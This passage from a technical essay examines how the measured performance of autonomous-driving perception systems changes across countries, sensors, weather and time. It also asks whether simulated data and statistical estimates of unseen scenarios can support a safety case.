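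Other experiments change the country and the sensors together. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, moved detectors that combine radar and camera between View-of-Delft, a Dutch dataset, and TJ4DRadSet, a Chinese one. These are the mAP scores for one of them, RCBEVDet:

| Move | Score at home | Score after the move | Score of a detector trained there |
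|---|---|---|---|
| Delft to China | 50.0% | 22.7% | 37.4% |
| China to Delft | 37.4% | 31.6% | 50.0% |

A safety case that relied on the home score would be wrong by 27.3 points for the Delft detector in China, but by only 5.9 points for the Chinese detector in Delft. However, a locally trained detector does 14.7 points better than the imported one in China and 18.4 points better in Delft. The Chinese detector loses little in Delft because the Delft recordings are easier for both detectors, which hides how poorly it suits them. A stable score after a move therefore doesn't show that a detector has adapted well.

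In an earlier paper, *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) traced much of such a loss to differences in car size. They trained the lidar detector PointRCNN on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, and tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. For clearly visible cars within 30 metres, it scored 11.9% AP, compared with 85.3% for the same detector trained on Waymo's data. The detector found most of the cars but drew boxes sized for German cars around them. When the researchers corrected each detected car's dimensions without changing its position, the score rose to 77.1%.

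Lidar measures only the near sides of a car, so the detector has to estimate how far the car extends beyond them. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) explains that the detector bases this estimate on the average sizes in its training data. Wang and colleagues partly corrected the estimate by resizing the cars in the training data to match the American average, which raised the score to 53.3%. Fine-tuning on ten labelled American scenes raised it to 70.9%.

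Newer methods also use unlabelled recordings from the new place. The detector labels them itself, and engineers retrain it on the labels that seem most reliable. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (2025) adds information from camera images to this process and compares it with earlier methods. The table gives AP for cars with the detector SECOND-IoU:

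| Move | No adaptation | Wang's size correction | 2025 method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9% | 37.6% | 69.8% | 73.5% |
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5% | 59.2% | 70.4% | 73.5% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2% | 18.6% | 24.6% | 34.9% |

The new method closes more than 90% of the gap on KITTI but only 42% on nuScenes, where correcting car sizes hardly helps. The sparser lidar in nuScenes is a likely reason, since Wang and colleagues counted about ten times as many laser points per car in Waymo's data. *GBlobs* (2025) gained more than 21 points from Waymo to KITTI without any target data, but it also lists the move from dense to sparse lidar as its main remaining limitation. It reports that tuning the training data for the target can often lower the score on the source dataset.

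### Weather and light

The large datasets differ in weather and light as well as place. According to Wang and colleagues, KITTI and Lyft's dataset contain only clear days, Argoverse adds night, and nuScenes and Waymo include both night and rain. Lyft recorded in Palo Alto, not far from two of Waymo's three cities, so testing a Lyft-trained lidar detector on Waymo's data gives a rough idea of how much training only on clear days lowers performance. For nearby, clearly visible cars, PointRCNN scored 87.0% on Waymo's data when trained on Lyft and 90.1% when trained on Waymo, with boxes required to match only as seen from above.

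A three-point gap is small. Lidar provides its own light, so darkness should affect it less than it affects a camera. But the average can hide a serious weakness. If 5% of the test scenes were rainy and the detector scored half as high in them, the overall score would fall by only about two points. To measure performance in rain or at night, a developer has to score those scenes separately.

Qiu and colleagues provide indirect evidence for cameras. During training, they altered the brightness, contrast and texture of the images, left the radar data unchanged, and taught the detector to respond less to such changes. Its score when moved from Delft to China rose from 22.7% to 27.1%, closing 30% of the gap to a local detector. Image appearance therefore seems to account for part of the loss, but the experiment does not separate weather and light from other differences in appearance, such as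 the camera or the buildings.

### A different sensor or mounting position

The Japanese company TIER IV tested a change of sensors while holding almost everything else constant. For *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025) recorded data from a robotaxi and a driverless bus in the same region of Japan and used the same labelling rules for both. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and smaller ones around the body. A roof lidar on a bus would leave large blind spots beside and behind it, so the bus carries its lidars at the front, rear and front corners.

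The detector CenterPoint scored 53.1% mAP on the bus recordings when trained on the taxi's data and 62.0% when trained on the bus's own. A shortage of data does not explain the loss, because the taxi dataset has about 21,000 frames and the bus dataset about 13,000. The loss varied widely among object classes. The taxi-trained detector scored 36.4% at detecting buses, while one trained on both datasets scored 86.6%. An operator that extends its service from taxis to buses on the same streets would therefore need new tests, even if the traffic matched the old test data exactly.

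Some of the performance lost in moving between public datasets comes from file conventions rather than the road. *MUSDA* (2026) moved a detector from nuScenes to Waymo, where it scored 25.8% for cars. Shifting the coordinates to make the datasets consistent raised this to 34.2%. Then discarding the recorded strength of the laser reflections, which differs between lidar models, raised it to 44.0%. But over the same two steps, the score for pedestrians fell from 17.3% to 12.2%.

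The largest drop is in networks that estimate distance from camera images. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) tested several of them by measuring the share of points whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The share was above 98% on KITTI, the dataset they were trained on, but below 25% on the new dataset. Networks with very different designs failed to a similar degree, and the paper concludes that the change in data caused the drop. However, the measure exaggerates errors that are consistent across all points. If a new camera made every object seem 30% farther away, the score would be zero, even though dividing every estimate by 1.3 would correct the error.

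Robustness also depends on the network's design. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) used simulated scenes to move detectors between camera layouts. The most robust detectors, such as BEVFormer, built a dense top-down map of the surroundings and looked up the matching image regions for each part of it.

### The passage of time

Few of these comparisons can isolate the effect of time, because datasets from different years usually also differ in place and equipment. KITTI was recorded in 2011 and Waymo's data several years later, so some of the difference in car size that Wang and colleagues attribute to geography may be due to cars getting larger over time. A cleaner experiment would be to drive the same car with the same sensors along the same streets several years apart.

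An old test set cannot show how a detector performs on things that appeared on the road after the data was collected. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of the people it encounters, and then electric scooters arrive. If riders become 2% of encounters and the detector misses a quarter of them, the overall miss rate doubles to about 1%. The old test set contains no scooters, so the miss rate measured on it is still 0.5%. Abrecht and colleagues therefore treat changes in the world and the way a team collects its data as separate sources of mismatch between test data and the road.

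### When the test set shares streets with the training set

A test set can also mislead when neither the world nor the sensors have changed. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) studied networks for online mapping, which draw the lane markings, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from its current sensor data. Such a network is useful where no stored map exists, so it has to work on streets that were not in its training data. But the standard datasets split training and test recordings by time, and the recording cars returned to the same places. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples lie within five metres of a training sample, as do 41.9% in Argoverse 2.

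Lilja and colleagues re-split both datasets so that training and test samples came from different streets. They kept the proportions of districts similar and, for nuScenes, also those of weather and times of day. On nuScenes, MapTRv2, the best camera-only network on the original split, fell from 72.7% to 26.2% mAP. On Argoverse 2, which covers more than three times the area, it fell from 65.3% to 55.2%. When the test data came from cities or districts entirely absent from training, the average scores were 21.4% on nuScenes and 45.5% on Argoverse 2.

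Two further results suggest that the networks had memorised the streets. A related network, MapTR, correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images. Using four times as many training frames from the same nuScenes drives raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original division but by at most 0.7 on the new one, where the test streets were new to the network.

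The right way to divide the data depends on the claim. A robotaxi that will serve only the streets in its training data may legitimately benefit from remembering them, and a test on unfamiliar streets would understate its performance. Its developer would still need to test it after roadworks have changed a layout it remembers. If the service will expand to new streets, only the score on unfamiliar streets is relevant. For object detectors, separating the data by time prevents the same moving car from appearing at the same spot in both sets, which is why these datasets use it, but a detector can still learn the local background.

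### Errors in the labels

Every score also depends on the labels being correct. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) warns that systematic labelling errors and omissions can keep even a large dataset from making a system more reliable. If annotators overlook a pedestrian in a test set and the detector does too, the miss isn't counted. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a recording and the annotators overlook 30, mostly distant or half-hidden ones. The detector misses 10 of the 970 labelled pedestrians and 20 of the 30 unlabelled ones. Its measured miss rate is 1.0%, but its true rate is 3.0%. The 10 unlabelled pedestrians it does find are counted as false detections.

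Labels for pedestrians that are not there have the opposite effect. If 0.5% of the labelled pedestrians are really posters or statues, a perfect detector will appear to miss 0.5% of pedestrians, and no test on that data can demonstrate a miss rate of 0.1%. Engineers can correct these labels by re-examining every disagreement between the detector and the labels. That also recovers the unlabelled pedestrians that the detector found, but not the 20 that it missed, because those produce no disagreement.

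A second team of annotators can help estimate how many pedestrians remain unlabelled. If one team finds 970 pedestrians, the other finds 960, and 940 appear on both lists, the standard estimate of the total is 970 × 960 / 940, or about 991. The two lists together contain 990, so only about one person would be missing from both. This assumes that the teams miss people independently, which is doubtful when darkness or a parked van hides the same person from both. Machine labelling makes independence even less likely. Abbaspour and colleagues describe pipelines in which large models draw the boxes and software checks them. If the labelling model learned from data similar to the detector's, the two are likely to miss the same people.

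Labels can also differ because datasets define their classes differently. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that a detector may give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong because the new dataset splits or merges categories differently. Part of a performance drop between datasets can therefore come from differing class definitions, which would not affect a car on the road. TIER IV used shared labelling rules, so such differences cannot explain its result.

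### Can the drop be predicted?

A developer may want to estimate a network's performance in a new city before paying people to label recordings from it. SafeML, a method that Aslansefat and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses statistical distances for this. During training, engineers store the distribution of the input data for each class. In the new city, they collect unlabelled data, let the network assign the classes, and measure how far the new distributions are from the stored ones. A small distance suggests that the network is still reliable, and a large distance suggests that its accuracy has fallen.

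In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tried the method on nuImages, a collection of 93,000 labelled street images. They cut out the labelled objects, trained a network to sort them into 23 classes, and compared the training and test data using five distance measures. The average accuracy was 91%. Road barriers had the lowest accuracy, 76%, and a high distance between training and test data, which the researchers attribute to barriers' varied shapes. They conclude that distance and accuracy are correlated, but they also write that the distance was greater for each class even where the accuracy was better, so it is unclear how consistently a larger distance meant more errors.

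The experiment did not involve a new place either. The researchers made their test set by randomly splitting the original validation images, so it came from the same cities and cameras. They cut out the objects using human labels, but in service a pedestrian the detector misses is never cut out. They also do not say how large a distance should cause concern.

Unlabelled data cannot show whether inputs and errors are related in the same way in a new place. Suppose a detector reports 100 pedestrians an hour in both an old city and a new one, with similar images and confidence. Labels show that 101 people were present in the old city. In the new city there may also have been 101, or there may have been 120 if the detector missed 20 people because of their clothing. SafeML relies on the assumption that a given statistical distance between datasets means the same loss of accuracy everywhere, which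 can be tested only with labels from the new city.

Performance loss is easier to predict when engineers can measure the change in conditions in advance. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered identical simulated scenes with many camera layouts and calculated a distance between layouts from their geometry. The distance correlated strongly with the loss of performance, and the paper recommends using it to rank moves between layouts by difficulty. A manufacturer can use such a ranking to decide which new vehicle model to test first, but not to predict that model's miss rate.

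A developer with data from several cities can also test on each city after training on the others. Lilja and colleagues did a version of this with Argoverse 2, in which MapTRv2 scored 48.8% on Pittsburgh, 47.2% on Miami and 40.5% on the other four cities together, each time after training on the rest. Scores in a new city might reasonably be expected to fall near this range, if that city is no more unusual than these. The developer can avoid that assumption by labelling a small random sample from the new city. With 20 misses in 1,000 independent encounters, the estimated miss rate would be 2%, give or take about 0.9 percentage points. This is too imprecise for a final safety claim, but it would reveal a collapse in performance like the ones between public datasets.

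### What does a lower score mean for safety?

AP can fall without the risk of a crash rising, partly because of the matching rule. Suppose a detector draws a box 4 metres long around an American pickup truck that is 5.3 metres long. If the box's width and height are also 10% too small, it fills only 61% of the correct box. Under the 70% rule, the truck counts as missed and the box as a false report. This error may be harmless for a car approaching from behind if the box places the truck's rear end correctly, but the missing length could matter a great deal for a car crossing behind the truck at a junction. *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) therefore proposes scoring how accurately a detector places the surfaces nearest to the sensor.

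An average score hides other differences. Even without a change of place, PointRCNN's score on KITTI falls from 84.9% for cars within 30 metres to 12.0% at 50 to 70 metres. A test set with a larger share of distant cars would lower the average even if the detector were unchanged, while a fault affecting only the nearest cars might barely change it. The average also doesn't reflect how severe each error is. Abrecht and colleagues describe a harmless error in which a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires the car to stop.

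Qian and colleagues also tested a driving planner on the Boston recordings and counted how often its planned paths led to a collision. The collision rate was 0.442% after training on Singapore data alone and 0.373% after training on all of nuScenes, which includes real Boston recordings. Training on Singapore data and generated images in the style of Boston gave the lowest rate, 0.350%, although detection and segmentation were still clearly worse than with all of nuScenes. The planner is a different network from the detector, and differences this small may be due to chance. Still, ranking the training sets by detection score gave a different order from ranking them by collision rate. To predict collisions from detection performance, a safety case needs a model like ISCaP, which links particular sequences of misperceptions to crashes.

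Production systems may lose much less performance than the public models in these experiments, because they usually train on far more data, combine several kinds of sensors and track objects over time. The experiments cannot show how much less. RCBEVDet uses both radar and camera and still lost more than half its score between Delft and China, so combining sensors is not a complete protection. Tracking can make up for missed detections over a few frames, but it helps much less if the detector fails to recognise a bus throughout the encounter because the lidars are in a different place.

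## Can simulated and synthetic images stand in for road data?

Every new city, season or sensor requires new labelled recordings. Bernhard (2024), in *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, a thesis written with the car-parts supplier ZF, notes that this material becomes repetitive as it grows, while dangerous situations and extreme weather remain rare. In a simulator, the engineer places the pedestrian, so nobody has to label the image by hand. The engineer can also choose how common fog is, whether 0.2% of the scenes or half of them.

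Bernhard rendered encounters between a car and a pedestrian in varying weather and light, ran the camera detector YOLOv5 on the images, and used the results to choose the next scenes. This method found failures efficiently, and retraining on them made the detector more robust in further simulated scenes. A safety case also needs evidence of whether the same encounters would have caused the same failures on a real street.

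### Which simulations test perception?

*Simulation* can mean simulating all or only part of a test. A survey, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), distinguishes six components of a test, each of which can be real or simulated. A real car, for example, can drive among virtual traffic. A claim about misperception depends mainly on what the perception component receives.

| Method | Input to the perception component | What engineers can change |
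|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Real sensor data | The software, but not the scene |
| Rendered scenes | Images or lidar points calculated from 3D models | Anything they have modelled |
| Neural reconstruction | Images from a 3D model learned from recordings | Viewpoint and, within limits, road users |
| Generated or altered images | Output of a learned image model | Weather, light, layout and appearance |
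| Object-level simulation | None | Traffic, and errors added to the object list |

Replay uses real signals, but the recorded scene cannot respond to the car, even if new software would have braked earlier. Rendering draws the scene much as a video game does and lets it respond fully. Neural reconstruction starts from recordings of a real street. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the street as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until their image matches the recordings. Generated images usually come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, often guided by a map of where the road, cars and trees should be.

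Object-level simulation gives the planning software a ready-made list of road users, so it does not test perception, however many kilometres the developer simulates. Engineers can remove road users from the list or shift their positions to see how the planner responds to perception errors, but they need other tests to find out how often such errors occur.

### The same miss rate with different misses

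To use simulated results in place of road data, a developer needs evidence that the simulated scenarios occur in the right proportions and that the perception component errs on simulated input as it would on real input.

The first is the familiar problem of estimating shares. A simulator makes them easy to set, but the developer still has to find out what they are in service. *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*, a method by Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla, tests whether a catalogue of scenarios can stand in for recorded road data. The result holds only for a given set of requirements and for the way the team recorded the data. Unspecified details have shares too. For example, a simulator with 20 pedestrian models fixes the mix of clothing and body shapes, even if nobody has compared that mix with real pedestrians.

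Equal average accuracy does not establish the second claim. Suppose a team films 1,000 pedestrians, recreates each of them in a simulator, and runs the same detector on both versions:

| | Pedestrians | Missed in real images | Missed in simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing | 200 | 18 | 2 |
| Other clothing | 800 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |

The miss rate is 2% in both versions. But in a city where half the pedestrians wear dark clothing in winter, the detector would miss 4.6% of all pedestrians, while the simulated results predict 1.6%. Reweighting reveals this error only because someone later measured the real misses.

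Counting how often the two versions agree can also be misleading. If the detector never misses the same pedestrian in both versions, its outputs still agree for 960 of the 1,000, or 96%, because most pedestrians are easy to detect. The share of real misses that the simulation reproduces is more useful, and here it is zero out of 20.

### One model on matched scenes

Simulators built from recordings do well when judged by average scores. *RealEngine* (2025) ran the same driving models on real sensor data and on simulated versions of it, using scenes from the Navsim benchmark, and scored the paths they planned. The scores differed by about 1%, but the comparison includes only sequences that scored above zero. In Navsim, a plan that hits another road user or leaves the road scores zero, so the 1% figure excludes these failures, which matter most to a safety case.

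*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) measures detection directly, by taking detectors trained on real images and running them on generated versions of real scenes. One detector, DETR3D, reached a mean average precision of nearly 70%. The test covered only cars, buses and trucks, so it offers no evidence about pedestrians. A good average could also hide different errors, as in the clothing example.

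An object-by-object comparison is more informative. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs each scene from the front camera alone, then renders the view from the front-left camera, for which real images are available. It runs a detector and a segmentation network, which outlines each object, on the real and rendered images and measures how closely the boxes and outlines match. The match was closer for the paper's method, GenRe+, than for the other methods tested. This is a demanding test because the reconstruction had to produce a view it had not been given, which is what developers want a simulator for.

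*Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt recorded city driving in the simulator CARLA and let a camera-based driving network steer through it. The network behaved more as it had on the real street when it was given images from Gaussian splatting than when it was given CARLA's ordinary graphics. The evaluation used a single urban scenario.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) trained ten diffusion generators to produce a synthetic counterpart for each of 96 images from KITTI, the Karlsruhe dataset. The generators imitated Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of the same drives with matching camera positions. Three fixed perception models then processed the real and synthetic images, one to predict a steering angle, one to mark the area where the car can drive, and one to mark lane lines.

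With the basic generator, the drivable areas in the real and synthetic images shared on average only 38% of their combined area. Safaei and colleagues classed three other generators as failures because their images were so poor, yet the overlap for these was higher, at 43 to 58%. An image that looks closer to its target therefore does not necessarily lead to a more faithful output.

Safaei and colleagues also examined which parts of an image each output depended on. They used an algorithm to find a small change to the pixels that would shift the output by a set amount, then mapped the changed pixels. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, the synthetic image ranked high for appearance and matching output, but its map differed strongly from the real image's. For instance, a steering model might rely on lane boundaries in the real image and on artefacts in the sky in the synthetic one. Its outputs would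 match for that scene, but there would be little reason to expect them to match for the next.

The figure of 426 is a rough guide. The rule ranks the comparisons against each other, so it would probably flag some cases even if all the generators were excellent. A second way of mapping the evidence also sometimes ranked the generators differently. But the broader finding held in 60 pairs from two other scenes, where the correlation between matching outputs and matching evidence was close to zero for all three models.

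It is unclear whether developers can remove this mismatch through training. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, reported that adjusting the generator to match the evidence improved the match on a set of 2,126 pairs. But when Safaei and colleagues retrained whole generators for the same purpose, they found no significant improvement over the basic generator.

### Failures on one side only

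A simulated street usually contains less than a real one. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trained lidar detectors on a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place, and applied them to real recordings from roadside sensors. In one real dataset, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were on street clutter that the twin did not contain. Testing in the twin could not have produced those false detections. The proportion may differ for lidar on a car, but a car's simulator can lack the same clutter.

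The twin's cars were also 15% shorter than real ones and returned half as many laser points. Differences like these are easy to miss with an overall measure of similarity. Matching only the density of laser points in each part of the scene made the simulated data score as similar to real data as two real samples do to each other, even though no objects were modelled. A safety case that reports such a score should therefore also compare the sizes and shapes of individual road users.

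Simulation can also produce failures that do not occur on the road. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared software-only simulation with real driving and with mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements. A camera-based driving network performed worse in software-only simulation, even in ordinary situations. The simulated camera images scored only 0.21 to 0.23 for similarity to real ones, on a scale where identical images score 1. Mixed reality came closer to real images and real behaviour. Zhao and colleagues consider failures that occur only in simulation tolerable, and hazards that simulation misses catastrophic. But even failures that occur only in simulation can cause problems for a learned detector, because retraining it to handle a renderer's quirks can change how it responds to real streets.

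### How close do the failure rates have to be?

A track test and its matching simulation can differ by chance, since neither necessarily gives the same result twice. In *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*, Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues at Daimler Truck and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology therefore require repeated real and virtual runs before they call a simulator validated. They call agreement in a single pair "plausibilization". Their method requires the same pass or fail results and similar paths and speeds. It does not compare perception errors, so a late detection could go unnoticed if the truck still braked in much the same way.

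Zhao and colleagues turn agreement into a statistical requirement. Let *θ̂*ʳ be the failure rate estimated from real scenarios and *θ̂*ˢ the rate estimated from simulated ones, using the same method of estimation. For a tolerance *ε* and a permitted error probability *α*, the simulator has what they call risk estimation fidelity if

P(|*θ̂*ˢ − *θ̂*ʳ| < *ε*) > 1 − *α*.

In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required probability is 95%.

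| Simulator | Scenarios | Near misses | Rate | Probability of agreement within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| First version, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved version | 2,000 | 58 | 2.90% | 95.1% |

The first version fails even with twice as many runs. The improved version narrowly passes, and the developer then uses it for 50,000 scenarios, which give a rate of 2.83%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points.

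That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a real rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and more simulation does not narrow this range unless there is independent evidence that the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues separate the difference between the two estimates into chance variation in the road sample, chance variation in the simulated sample, and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce only the chance variation in the simulated sample. Even if the simulator matched the 3.4% exactly after unlimited runs, the probability that its rate was within 1 percentage point of the real rate would be only 78%. The developer would need about 1,260 real scenarios to raise that probability to 95%.

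Checking a simulator against road data is even harder when failures are rare. If the real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 road scenarios contain no failures. In that case, a simulator in which the car never fails would appear to match the road perfectly. Zhao and colleagues warn of this problem and acknowledge that the normal approximation in their example breaks down when failures are rare.

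They also caution that similar rates can come from very different failures. In the clothing example, the overall rates agree exactly, but the rates for dark clothing are 9% and 1%. A developer can reduce this problem by applying the requirement to each condition separately, but each condition then needs its own real data, including enough failures to compare.

### What do the UN rules ask of a simulator?

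The UN rules of 2026 focus more on how the manufacturer built and checked its simulation. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers must demonstrate the credibility of their track and road tests and of their simulation toolchain, the models and programs that produce the virtual tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the simulation section is "extremely prescriptive", with requirements down to the qualifications of individual staff.

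The approach has precedents. An earlier UN regulation, on driver assistance, has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains. The EU rules for fully automated vehicles call for criteria to judge the results of such toolchains, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on the assessment.

The draft guidance to the 2026 rules explains the credibility frameworks without adding obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. One of the Commission's April proposals, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let assessors run their own confirmatory tests virtually, provided the tests are within the toolchain's scope and capability. If a manufacturer has validated its camera model only in daylight, an assessor could reasonably refuse to rely on it for a night test.

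Officials have not yet agreed how much error a virtual test may have. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports on a May workshop about using virtual tests more widely in vehicle rules. Most participants wanted to build on the automated driving regulation, but they had not yet agreed how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

Zhao and colleagues ask for comparable failure counts from the road and the simulator, whereas the UN assessment uses evidence about the toolchain and the people who run it. Skilled staff and careful documentation would not by themselves reveal that a detector misses people in dark clothing only in real images, and matching counts could be a coincidence if the sample is small. There is good reason to include both kinds of evidence in a safety case that relies on simulated perception tests, along with the matched-scene comparison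 of which road users the detector misses in the real and simulated versions of a scene.

### Can a simulator be trusted where there are no recordings?

All these comparisons require real data from the condition being simulated. A developer can check simulated drizzle against recorded drizzle, but simulators are most needed for cases nobody has recorded, such as a child running across an unlit road in dense fog, and these are the hardest to validate.

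Zhao and colleagues accept that agreement on a limited sample cannot prove a simulator faithful. They propose, but leave for future work, a Bayesian argument that combines the statistics with evidence that the simulator's physical models are appropriate and that its developers built it well. The proposal suits the parts of a scene that follow known physics. Fog scatters light in the same way whether or not a child is in it, so engineers can check simulated fog against measurements in real fog, and the simulated child against a dummy on a dark track. A generator trained on clear-weather recordings has no comparable basis for its fog.

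However, physical models describe the light that reaches the camera, and a neural network may respond to image flaws that no physical measurement would identify as important. The developer can test for this by withholding a condition for which real data exist. For example, the developer could tune the simulator without recordings of heavy rain, use it to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss in heavy rain, and compare the predictions with results on real recordings. The GenRe+ experiment, which withheld a camera, is a limited version of this test. Accurate predictions for heavy rain would still be only indirect evidence about dense fog, and that evidence is weaker the more the two conditions differ.

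Simulation is easier to justify when developers use it to find failures. If the detector misses the simulated child, the team can stage the scene with a dummy and see whether the failure is real, so an inaccurate simulator wastes some effort but does not lead to a false claim of safety. A simulated success does not prompt a physical check, so its value depends entirely on the simulator. A developer who counts simulated successes towards a failure rate should therefore also report the rate without them. In the earlier fog example, five tests without a failure lowered the bound from about 0.003 to about 0.001. If all five were simulated and the simulator's fog is wrong, the bound goes back to about 0.003.

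## Can a safety case cover conditions the tests never contained?

Developers can at least name dense fog, and so can simulate it or exclude it from the ODD. Cars in service also encounter conditions that nobody listed. Reweighting cannot help with these, so a safety case has to include either an estimate of how much is missing from the list or reasons why the missing conditions would do little harm.

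### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| Unknown | An unforeseen costume that the detector handles well | An unforeseen costume that makes the detector miss the wearer |

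A scenario can move between these groups. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. A worker in a yellow jacket was an unknown hazardous scenario for that system until Koopman's team found the problem and made it a known one, which the developers could address by retraining the system or keeping the car away from roadworks.

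Betschinske and colleagues explain that the standard sets different tasks for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers test the known ones directly, on components such as the sensors and on the whole vehicle. For the unknown ones, they must show that the residual risk is acceptable, and the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. A long drive without an event has an advantage over any list here, because it is evidence about everything the car met on those roads, including things the developer never noticed.

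Unknown conditions can be common. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however often it occurs on the road. High-visibility vests, for example, are an everyday sight but rarely appear in recordings from routes that avoid roadworks. Better sampling would soon reveal a gap like that, but not events so rare that even a perfectly representative test would probably miss them.

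### The heavy-tail argument

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two cases. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and the developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every kind of surprise that turns up. The cases differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are.

| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
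| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in a billion miles | Almost certainly all | About 1,000 |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, the developer has fixed about 1,000 problems and made the car 1% safer. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the car and fixing each failure.

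The conclusion depends on the shape of the distribution. Let *λ*ᵢ be the number of encounters per mile with kind *i*, and *T* the test distance. The tests miss that kind with a probability of e^(−*λ*ᵢ*T*), so the rate of surprises that remains after the fixes is

*R*(*T*) = Σ *λ*ᵢ e^(−*λ*ᵢ*T*).

The kinds of surprise that turn up less than about once per test distance must therefore not only be numerous but also make up a large share of all surprises. The IBM systems mentioned earlier had many rare faults, but those faults caused only a small share of the failures.

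Real traffic may well lie between Koopman's two cases. Suppose the number of kinds with a rate above *λ* grows in proportion to *λ*^(−*a*) as *λ* gets smaller, for some *a* between 0 and 1. Then *R*(*T*) falls in proportion to *T*^(−(1−*a*)). Ten times as much testing removes 68% of the remaining surprises if *a* = 0.5, but only 21% if *a* = 0.9.

Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the evidence for such a distribution is indirect. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a power law with one or two parameters describes the randomness in how both people and automated vehicles drive, especially in the rare extremes. This supports a heavy tail in vehicle behaviour but provides little evidence about how many kinds of object or scene can cause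 a detector to fail.

A developer with a test fleet can check this directly, because *R*(*T*) is also the rate at which new kinds of surprise appear after *T* miles. If that rate falls sharply as mileage grows, the tail is probably not very heavy. In Koopman's second case, the rate would be almost as high after a billion miles as at the start.

Even a light tail helps only if the fixes work. In the later essay, Koopman suggests that networks trained end to end, meaning from sensor data straight to driving commands, may be hard to fix. Once such a network has learned a bad behaviour, engineers may struggle to find training data that corrects it.

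### Estimating the unseen share

The record of what has appeared so far contains information about what has not. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break German ciphers during the Second World War. Their estimate is

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of encounters so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

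Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 encounters with road users, and 30 kinds appear only once. Then 30 of the encounters have no match of the same kind among the other 9,999, so a new encounter should be of an unseen kind about 0.3% of the time. If another ten kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16% to 0.44%.

The estimate differs between the two developers in Koopman's cases, although each has seen about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In the case with many kinds of surprise, about 990 of the surprises are the only one of their kind, so the next one has an estimated 99% chance of being a new kind. In the case with few kinds, almost certainly no kind has appeared only once, so the estimate is zero.

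The 0.3% does not measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are. A cautious developer could assume that the detector fails in all of them, as in the confidence bound for a class with no tests. With a target failure rate of 0.1%, that assumption rules out the claim however well the detector handles everything else. Meeting the target would require showing that the detector handles more than two thirds of the unseen kinds.

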